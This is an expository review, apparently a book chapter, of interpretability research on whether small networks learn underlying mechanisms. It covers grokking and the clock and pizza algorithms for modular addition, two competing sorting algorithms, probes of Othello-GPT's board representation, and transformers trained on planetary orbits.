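Researchers do not always need a unique explanation of a network to decide whether it represents a mechanism. For a network trained on the counter, whether every explanation includes the counter's position, or some include only patterns of recent moves, would matter much more than which units encode the position. The XOR results are troubling because the competing explanations differed on the algorithm itself, though such a small network may have unusually many competing explanations.

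### Learning new labels for old positions

Vafa and colleagues' inductive-bias probe tests how a network learns a new task. It doesn't examine internal activity, so it avoids the choice of map. For the counter, the researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, then trained the network further (fine-tuning) on 100 sequences labelled by where the counter ended up. They repeated this with 100 such data sets, starting from the same network each time, and compared the resulting predictions on other sequences.

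Let φ(x) be the position where sequence x ends, and let m(x) be the fine-tuned network's prediction for it. The two measures, averaged over the data sets, are

- **respecting state** = P(m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′))
- **distinguishing state** = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

The first is high if sequences that end at the same position get the same prediction. The second is high if sequences that end at different positions often get different predictions.

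Suppose again that positions 1 and 4 are red and the others blue, and that there are ten test sequences, two ending at each position. Five pairs of sequences end at the same position and 40 pairs end at different ones. A network that relies on position labels four sequences red and six blue. The sequences in each same-position pair get the same colour, so the network scores 1 for respecting state. Of the other 40 pairs, 4 × 6 = 24 get different colours, so it scores 24/40, or 0.6, for distinguishing state.

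If a network that relies on legal moves labels 2, 3 and 4 blue, only the two sequences that end at 1 are red. The network still scores 1 for respecting state, but only 2 × 8 = 16 of the 40 pairs get different colours.

| Hypothetical network | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on position | 1 | 0.6 |
| Relies on legal moves | 1 | 0.4 |
| Relies on position, but gets one sequence ending at 3 and one ending at 4 wrong | 0.6 | 0.55 |
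| Calls everything blue | 1 | 0 |

Over all 32 ways to colour the five positions, the network that relies on position averages 0.5 for distinguishing state, and the one that relies on legal moves averages 0.35. Random guessing would also average 0.5 for distinguishing state, but it would score only 0.5 for respecting state, so both measures are needed.

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They tested five kinds of network: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory), a transformer, and two versions of Mamba, which also passes a running state from one token to the next. For comparison, they trained networks with random initial weights on the same labelled examples. These are the scores with five positions:

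| Network | Respecting state, random start | Respecting state, trained on moves | Distinguishing state, random start | Distinguishing state, trained on moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Scores were high with two positions and fell as the line got longer, and the transformer consistently did worst. Earlier training on moves made every network better at respecting state, so they had learned something from it that helped with the new labels, but none came close to generalising by position alone.

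To find out what the networks relied on instead, Vafa and colleagues split the second measure in two. The transformer scored 0.63 on pairs of different positions with the same legal moves, such as 2 and 3, and 0.71 on pairs with different legal moves, such as 1 and 3. The other networks showed the same tendency, with Mamba scoring 0.76 and 0.93. The networks were somewhat more likely to confuse positions that allowed the same moves. But a network that relied only on legal moves would have scored 0 on the first kind of pair, so legal moves explain only part of the result. Inconsistent predictions probably explain some of the rest, since the networks often gave different labels to sequences that ended at the same position.

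The test has the advantage over ordinary probes that it does not depend on how a network encodes the position. But researchers must specify the states in advance, and a high score would not show where or how the network represents them. Vafa and colleagues also report low scores for Othello and planetary orbits. A low score shows that a network does not readily rely on the specified states when it learns something new. The network may still use them for its original task, and some critics think that fine-tuning damages the representation the test is supposed to measure.

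## Small networks trained on arithmetic and sorting

Researchers can more easily judge what a network has learned when they know the correct rule and the network is small enough for them to examine its parts. Simple arithmetic and sorting tasks have known rules that small networks can learn. Several solutions may still fit the training data, but researchers can often work out which one a network uses and find inputs where it fails.

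### Grokking

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Modulo 17, there are 289 pairs of numbers to add. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) describes a network trained on 158 of them. It answered all 158 correctly after about 400 steps, but took about 7,000 steps to get half of the other pairs right and about 10,500 to get 90 per cent right. Its final accuracy on those other pairs was between 96 and 99 per cent.

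Grokking is a delayed jump to correct answers on unseen cases, long after a network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. They presented every number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about size or order only from the equations. In their most striking run, on division modulo 97, a transformer trained on half of the equations fitted them within 1,000 steps. It showed almost no sign of generalising before step 100,000 and needed nearly a million steps to get the remaining equations right.

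Most later experiments use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps helping reduce the loss. Power and colleagues left weight decay out of the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin.

### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network computes after grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs modulo 113. The network's procedure depends on a whole number k, called a frequency, which sets the angle w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus.

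1. The network turns a and b into the angles wa and wb, and represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It finds the cosine and sine of the combined angle from the identities

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is a weighted sum of the two values from the second step. The score reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

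Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. Each unit is a turn of 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 becomes 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 becomes 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give a combined cosine of −0.22 and a combined sine of 0.97, which belong to an angle of 102.9 degrees, or two units. The scores are:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
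|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The highest score belongs to 2, which is correct because 9 − 7 = 2.

With a larger modulus, a single frequency gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the correct one. Modulo 113, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. The network added up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scored high at all five.

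Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing frequencies from the network's outputs. Removing any of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. Evidence of this kind was missing for the carried 1 in Llama 3.1.

The computer that produced the training data presumably added whole numbers and took the remainder, without using cosines. The network therefore captured the structure of modular addition, in which the numbers form a closed cycle, but not the steps that generated the answers.

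### What happens before the jump

Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to track the general solution as it formed. They repeatedly removed the frequencies from the partly trained network and measured how much worse it did on its training pairs.

For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised the training pairs, and its answers hardly depended on the frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses stayed almost flat, but the network's answers to the training pairs depended increasingly on the frequencies. From epoch 9,400 to about 14,000, the memorised part faded and the test loss suddenly fell. The network had built the general procedure well before it could answer new pairs correctly. Until then, what it had memorised interfered with the procedure's answers.

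Weight decay probably drives the change. Once a network has memorised its examples, the loss is almost zero and causes little further change in the weights, but weight decay continues to shrink them. The general procedure produces the same answers with smaller weights than the memorised table. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay removes the remaining noise.

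### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this procedure the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, and argued that some networks use another, the pizza. The clock must multiply cosines and sines. A transformer can do this through *attention*, which sets how much information it takes from each earlier token. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, which makes multiplication harder.

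The pizza procedure also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding the angles. In the example modulo 7, the midpoint between 5 and 4 lies at 231.4 degrees. The midpoint between 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, lies in the opposite direction, at 51.4 degrees. Every pair with this sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. It can do that with absolute values, which treat opposite directions alike and are easy to build from ordinary units.

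The method is weak for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre, where the lines are close together. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 of the way from the centre to the edge, but the midpoint of 6 and 3 is only 0.22 of the way. The score for the correct answer should therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are, and it did so much more in the network with fixed attention than in the standard one. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

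Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They grouped first-layer units by frequency and examined each group's activity as a whole, including in the networks released by Zhong and colleagues. The activity formed a nearly identical flat disc of midpoints in the supposed clock and pizza networks, with two dimensions covering more than 99 per cent of the variation. In practice, they did not find the pure clock, in which the first layer already encodes the combined angle.

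Networks that received the two numbers' representations side by side, rather than added together, kept both angles separate. Their activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened torus, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all these networks use the same algorithm, some with a lower-dimensional representation.

Whether that makes them "the same" depends on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. All of these networks place the numbers on circles and read the answer from an angle. But the theorem behind the unified account is proved only for networks in which each first-layer unit adds a wave in one number to a wave in the other. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy had circular representations of the numbers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and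 the researchers did not explain most of these.

### Shared cores and redundant copies

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looks for what independently trained networks have in common, without assuming that they use a particular algorithm. The method selects directions along which a layer's activity varies a lot and strongly affects the output. These directions form an *algorithmic core* if keeping only them preserves the network's performance and removing them reduces it to near chance.

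He first trained three transformers on a Markov chain with four states, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The networks' weights were almost unrelated. Each network had a three-dimensional core within its 64 dimensions of activity, and the cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. But after a change of axes, their activity had an average correlation of about 0.99. The rule that best described how each core changed from one token to the next had the same characteristic rates (eigenvalues) as the chain. Training therefore recovered the dynamics of this very simple system in all three networks, although each network represented them in different directions.

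Schiffman then trained three transformers on addition modulo 53. Each formed a core as it grokked, around epoch 800. He fitted a linear rule to how the core's activity changed when the answer increased by one, and the rule was a set of rotations. This supports the account in terms of angles, because the method did not assume a circle. The networks differed in which frequencies they used and how many.

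With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 by epoch 20,000. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but reducing performance to chance required removing more and more dimensions. The networks were adding redundant copies of the computation at other frequencies, approaching the maximum of 26 frequencies possible modulo 53. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed compact.

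The penalty on large weights produces extra copies because it depends on the squares of the weights. Suppose the correct answer's score must be 1 higher than any other answer's. One copy with strength 1 gives this lead with a penalty of 1² = 1. Four copies, each with strength 1/4, give the same total lead with a penalty of 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, so a network with more parts can have a smaller penalty.

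These copies make removal harder to use as a test, because removing one frequency from a heavily redundant network may do little harm even though the network uses it. The copies also fall short of Kumar and colleagues' ideal of representing each concept once, although each copy is orderly and consistent with the others.

The number of units that carry out the computation can vary too. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 with a range of learning rules, which are rules for turning errors into weight changes. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same computation with angles. But a common rule concentrated it in the equivalent of about 154 of a layer's 256 units, while a version that equalised the learning signal's size across units spread it over about 254. The spread-out networks coped better with the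 loss of units, but the concentrated ones, despite using the same algorithm, learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using units that had been almost idle during addition.

### Two ways to sort

In the addition experiments, the general solution eventually replaced the memorised one. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found a task where training can settle permanently on a solution that works only for familiar cases. They trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers in ascending order. At each step, a network had to find the smallest number in the list that was larger than the one it had just produced. Every training list was new, so the networks could not memorise the lists, and all the networks reached perfect accuracy.

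The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each network. Some networks still sorted perfectly because they had learned a single-stage solution that uses only the first attention layer. The accuracy of the others fell to almost zero because they had learned a two-stage solution that uses both. On longer lists, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect, while the single-stage networks failed.

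The reason is that longer lists have smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers. If a list contains 16 of the numbers from 1 to 256, the average gap is about 15. With 128 numbers it is about 2, and with all 256 every gap is 1. A single-stage network's attention spreads over several numbers just above the current one, and later parts of the network select the right one. This works when few numbers are close together. In one test, networks trained on lists of 32 numbers were given 32 consecutive numbers, which random training data would practically never contain. The single-stage networks got only 89 per cent of the steps right, while the two-stage networks made no mistakes.

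In two-stage networks, the first layer deals mainly with small gaps and the second with larger ones. The first layer also seems to narrow the second layer's search. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number, the second layer usually attended to a number between the current one and the chosen one.

Very small differences in the starting weights determined which of the two solutions a network learned. When both layers began with weights of the same typical size, 0.01, 26 per cent of networks became two-stage. Raising the second layer's starting weights to 0.013 increased this to 100 per cent, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger weights develops first and may solve the task before the other starts to contribute. The two-stage solution was also more common when the numbers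 came from a larger range, and the single-stage one was more common in wider networks. The length of the training lists also had an effect, but not in a consistent direction.

Like the fifty-move rule for the counter, the single-stage sorter is a heuristic that fails in situations that training rarely includes. It is also simpler, in that it uses fewer layers, which counts against the idea that a preference for simplicity will lead to the general rule. A preference for more layers is no safer. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks did better on longer lists, because the two-stage ones did poorly when many numbers were close to the minimum.

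The failure at sorting also depended on the architecture. Each layer in the main experiment had one attention head. In a comparison with two heads per layer, every network was single-stage and sorted longer lists correctly.

### A heuristic that mathematicians already used

For some problems, the best-known practical method is itself a heuristic. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its *rank* describes its solutions in whole numbers and fractions. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many such solutions, while a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many, one of which is enough to generate the others, apart from a finite set.

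Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers to distinguish these two ranks. For each curve, a network received 128 numbers. The number at each prime position comes from counting the solutions to the curve's equation modulo that prime, and these numbers determine the rest. The networks were right about 99 per cent of the time. Many test curves had close relatives in the training data with identical inputs, but the network Konda studied most closely still scored 98.9 per cent on curves with no known relatives there.

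Number theorists estimate the rank with the Mestre–Nagao sum, which multiplies the number for each prime p by log p / p and adds the results. After scaling, the sum tends to be near 1/2 for rank 0 and near −1/2 for rank 1. Konda found that the unit that best separated the two ranks had learned nearly these weights, with a correlation of 0.952. The order of the weights by size matched even more closely, at 0.997, but almost any weights that shrink as the primes grow would score highly on this measure.

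The network also does more than compute this sum. The sum alone separates the ranks with a score of about 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the network scored at least 0.999. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the network rediscovered an important part of a known method, but the rest of its method is less clear. Konda's results also show that the attention a prime receives can be a poor guide to its effect on the answer. The prime 11 received the most attention in one part of the network, but swapping its activity had little effect. Swapping the activity for 31 had the largest effect, although 31 received almost no attention in that part of the network.

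The 50 networks agreed on at least 98.8 per cent of test curves, although mixing the weights of any two produced a much worse network. As with Schiffman's Markov chains, training produced networks with very different weights that compute nearly the same function. Here, however, their agreement did not show that they had found the mechanism, because the sum estimates a curve's rank without finding any of the solutions that define it.

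### Weight decay, data and the general rule

Weight decay makes grokking faster and more reliable. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports that when networks were trained on 40 per cent of the pairs in addition modulo 97, every run with weight decay generalised within 6,000 steps, while some runs without it needed more than 500,000. Schiffman found that doubling weight decay roughly halved the delay between memorising and generalising.

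Researchers disagree about whether grokking requires weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting). *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the structure of angles forms. But Power and colleagues' network grokked without it in their million-step run. They also found that random noise in training helps, so other pressures may sometimes have the same effect more slowly. Some training settings don't lead to the general rule. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), which covers 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, some networks grokked, some only memorised the training pairs, some never fitted them, and some fitted them and then forgot them.

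The amount of data matters too, as the argument about short descriptions predicts. Power and colleagues found that on a task of combining rearrangements of five objects, when the network had between 25 and 30 per cent of the equations, taking away a further 1 per cent lengthened the time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With enough data, training and test performance improve together. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 theory by Varma and colleagues that explains grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one, in which weight decay favours the more efficient circuit. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when it is trained further on a much smaller data set.

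More data did not always help. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues' networks only memorised the training equations in the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of all the equations. The sorting experiments had a practically unlimited supply of new lists, but almost none contained the closely packed numbers that would have revealed the flaw in the single-stage solution.

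Variety also matters when the data come from several mechanisms. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed collection of Markov chains, each with its own probabilities for moving between ten states. A network can memorise the chains, work out which one produced the current sequence and look up its probabilities. It can also use a general method that works for chains outside the collection, counting which states have followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

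The networks memorised when there were few chains, and switched abruptly to the general method and kept it when there were many. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first but later replaced it with memorisation, which gave a lower training loss. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold in the number of chains to a race between the two circuits, and suggest that above the upper threshold the network can no longer store all the chains.

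The memorising networks were the ones that represented the mechanisms behind their training data. The networks that generalised did not need to store any particular chain, only a way to estimate a new one from its output. Learning the mechanisms behind the training data can therefore differ from learning a rule that works elsewhere. With an intermediate number of chains, further reducing the loss favoured learning the training chains at the expense of the general rule.

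## The Othello experiments

The best-known test of whether sequence prediction produces a representation of the underlying system uses the board game Othello. It resembles the example of the counter on a line, but the moves determine the state of a board instead of a position, and working out the board is much harder. Researchers have studied the same small network since 2022 and still disagree about what it has learned.

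### A network that receives only moves

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Black can open with E3, for example, because the white disc on E4 then lies between E3 and a black disc on E5. Discs can change colour many times, so a list of the squares played does not directly show the current colour of each disc.

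In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the squares played so far, each as an arbitrary token, and had to predict the next one. The training data included no description of the board, the two colours or the flipping of discs. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network.

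Memorising games cannot explain the low error rate. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of them, then trained another network on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. However, the arrangements of discs that make a move legal also occur after the other three openings, so a network that had learned many separate local patterns could pass this test too.

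### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent they misclassified with an untrained network. Non-linear probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the trained network's seventh layer.

Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this result did not impress her at first, because a non-linear probe might be computing the board state itself. But the same kind of probe got about 26 per cent of squares wrong on an untrained network, so training had made the board easier to decode from the network's activations.

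The researchers also edited the network's activity until the probe decoded a different state for one square, then let the network continue and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have learned the right moves for these boards from examples, so this is strong evidence that it computes legal moves from something like a board.

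### Mine and theirs

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of the doubt about the probes by changing the disc labels from black and white to "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it was) and "theirs" (belonging to the opponent). Linear probes then classified 99.5 per cent of squares correctly, up from about 75 per cent.

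The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is. If "mine" is 1 and "theirs" is −1, and Black's turn is 1 and White's is −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is 1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot reproduce this product, so a linear probe for colour fails even though the network's activations contain the information.

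Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to edit the model's representation of the board. They changed the owner of a disc by adding one vector to the activity at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

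Garg later used a simple model to calculate a floor, the score a probe could get without any information about flips. For each square, the model received whether anyone had played there, who had done so and how long ago. It classified 80 per cent of squares correctly as black, white or empty. The linear probe for black and white scored 74 per cent, so its result is not evidence that the network tracks flips. For mine and theirs, the floor was 81 per cent and the linear probe scored 99, covering 92 per cent of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, so the main finding still holds. Garg notes that the floor would be higher if the simple model estimated flips by rough rules. Some researchers think that the network itself uses such rules.

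The directions that the probes find also have some order. A linear probe for the whole board uses 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced these with one vector for each square and one for each state, which the probe combines by multiplication. This probe also reached 99 per cent accuracy. Its vectors for the squares reflected the board's rows and columns, although nobody had given it that layout. This is more interesting than the compression of the squares, which was only slight: the probe used 52 dimensions for them, and 64 would have been enough to give each square its own.

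### Many local rules

The probes show that the network represents the board, but not how it computes that representation. In 2024 a group of student researchers examined individual units to find out. As Mitchell recounts, they concluded that the network combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One unit responds when someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is right if the new disc captured along that row, but it can be wrong if the capture was along a column or a diagonal. Other rules usually correct such mistakes.

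In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each unit's activity with a decision tree, which makes each prediction from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. The trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units examined in layer 5. Many of these 913 units detect a pattern that makes one particular move legal.

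To test whether the units affect the network's output, Singh and colleagues switched off those linked to one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares outside the central sixteen, this cut the move's probability to below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with that pattern. When a different pattern made the move legal, the probability fell that far in only 0.8 per cent of positions. The units therefore have roughly the effect expected from their rules, but the network usually has other ways of finding the same move. The paper also cites work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move. These circuits do not fit the description of local rules.

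Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions correctly in these positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The network seems to use the board and the shortcuts together.

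### New tasks

Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks rely on the board when they learn something new. They trained the same five kinds of network as for the counter, this time on 20 million games of Othello. The transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. They then applied their inductive-bias probe, assigning random labels to boards instead of positions. A perfect score on either measure is again 1.

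| Network | Respecting state, random start | Respecting state, trained on moves | Distinguishing state, random start | Distinguishing state, trained on moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Training on Othello made the transformer no more consistent about sequences that led to the same board, and worse at telling different boards apart. The other networks became more consistent but also distinguished fewer boards. The transformer was especially likely to treat different boards as the same when they had the same legal moves. It scored 0.46 for distinguishing these boards and 0.63 for distinguishing boards with different legal moves.

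These results are hard to reconcile with a linear probe that gets 99 per cent of squares right. The discrepancy may arise partly because the test treats every board as a separate state with its own random label. A network that encodes the 64 squares separately will tend to give similar labels to boards that differ in only one or two squares, which lowers its score for distinguishing state. Boards with the same legal moves are also probably more alike than average. All the test sequences came from different orderings of the same ten opening moves, so the scores are weak evidence about later positions.

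This does not explain why the transformer was no better than an untrained one at giving the same label to the same board. Its activity also encodes which discs have just flipped, which depends on the order of the moves. A network fine-tuned on 100 examples might use such details instead of the board.

Training on moves did help with less artificial tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a transformer that started from random weights. When the task was to predict which half of the board held more of Black's discs, the figures were 97 and 86 per cent. Some of the network's information about the board evidently transfers to new tasks, at least when the answer depends on simple totals.

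The choice of training games also matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises earlier work by Vafa, Chen and colleagues on a network trained on championship games. The network could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. A network trained on random games did not have these problems. Random play reaches a wider variety of boards, but the championship collection that Li and colleagues used was also far smaller, at about 140,000 games, so it is unclear whether the variety or the quantity of games matters more.

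### Two sets of rules in one network

A network that had only a collection of rules tied to one game might need a second collection, and a second representation of the board, for a game with different rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested this by training transformers on equal numbers of games from ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, a capture flips only the two outermost trapped discs. The same moves are often legal in both games but lead to different boards.

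The network used nearly the same directions to represent both games' boards, with a similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical). A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. A small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers determined which game's rules the network applied where the two conflicted. Chawla and colleagues measured the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games, before any earlier move had revealed which game was being played. Ordinary Othello's moves received 48 per cent of that probability. Adjusting the circuit could raise this share to 68 per cent or reduce it to 1 per cent.

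The network did not always represent both boards. In another variant, players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them, and different moves are legal. Of 20 million random games of this variant, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. Given a long sequence that was legal in both games, the network represented the ordinary board accurately (about 99 per cent of squares correct) but the variant's board poorly (67 per cent). Representing the second board as well would have reduced the loss in almost no training games.

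So the network represents the board in a common format across the sets of rules. But it trained on 20 million games under each set, and the experiment does not show how easily it could learn a new set.

Cao and colleagues looked for the rules in Othello-GPT's activity more directly. They inserted three kinds of illegal move into games: playing on an occupied square, playing where no opposing disc would be trapped, and playing out of turn. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the three kinds of illegal move from each other. This is not very surprising, since the model needs much of the same information to predict legal moves.

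Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the network's activity shifts from one move to the next and checks for a point after which the shifts become smaller. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. This rose to about 75 per cent after a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had re-expressed the activity as a small number of active features. The signal is weak, and they do not claim that it affects the network's behaviour.

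### Whether local rules amount to the game

A network that uses local rules may still represent the mechanism, because Othello's own test for a legal move is local. A move is legal if at least one line from the square contains the right discs. An ordinary computer program would check the squares and lines one after another. A network with accurate units for every pattern performs the same checks in parallel, so there is no reason to call its method a heuristic.

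Working out the board from the moves is different because each flip depends on the board before it, and a game can last 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as moves to update the board one move at a time. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to take a shortcut. The rule about A4 is a heuristic because it is wrong in some positions and depends on other rules to correct it.

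The evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation is therefore much better than the evidence that it represents how the board changes. Mitchell compares the network to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions well without a simple account of their motion.

If the network relies on approximate rules, it should make more mistakes in unusual situations, such as after a pass. A player with no legal move must miss a turn, but the list of moves does not record this, so the network has to infer it from the board. Garg found that the network's top prediction was legal in 99.94 per cent of all positions but in only 98.67 per cent of those after a pass, an error rate more than twenty times as high.

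Mitchell suggests testing the network on a 10 × 10 board to see whether it has learned the game in a more abstract form. Othello-GPT has no tokens for the 36 extra squares, so it would need further training, and the result would depend on how much training it got.

A cleaner experiment would leave one rare situation out of the training data, such as the chance to capture six discs along a particular edge. Researchers would have to exclude every game in which that capture was available, even if nobody made it, or the network could learn that the move was illegal. If the network then predicted the capture correctly, it would have applied what it learned from other lines to a capture that was not in its training data. If it failed only on that capture, that would be good evidence that it learns each line separately, even though it might still track the board accurately in every ordinary game.

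## Planetary orbits, fluids and other physical systems

The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board is stronger than the evidence that it represents how the board changes. Scientists have two accounts of planetary motion, which allow a clearer test of this difference. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described a planet's orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived that shape from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Both accounts predict the same path for a lone planet, but only Newton's also covers cases such as a comet that passes close to Jupiter.

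### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. They recorded the positions of the star and planets every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, gave each interval its own token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999).

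They next tested whether the network relied on Newton's mechanics when it learned something new. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the forces at 1 per cent of the points in the orbits of our own Solar System. Its predictions for the other points were poor. One per cent should have been enough, since a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities did well by averaging the forces at the two most similar labelled points.

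A larger test used the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated one-planet systems. Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits data, to the fine-tuned network's predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of the formulas was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

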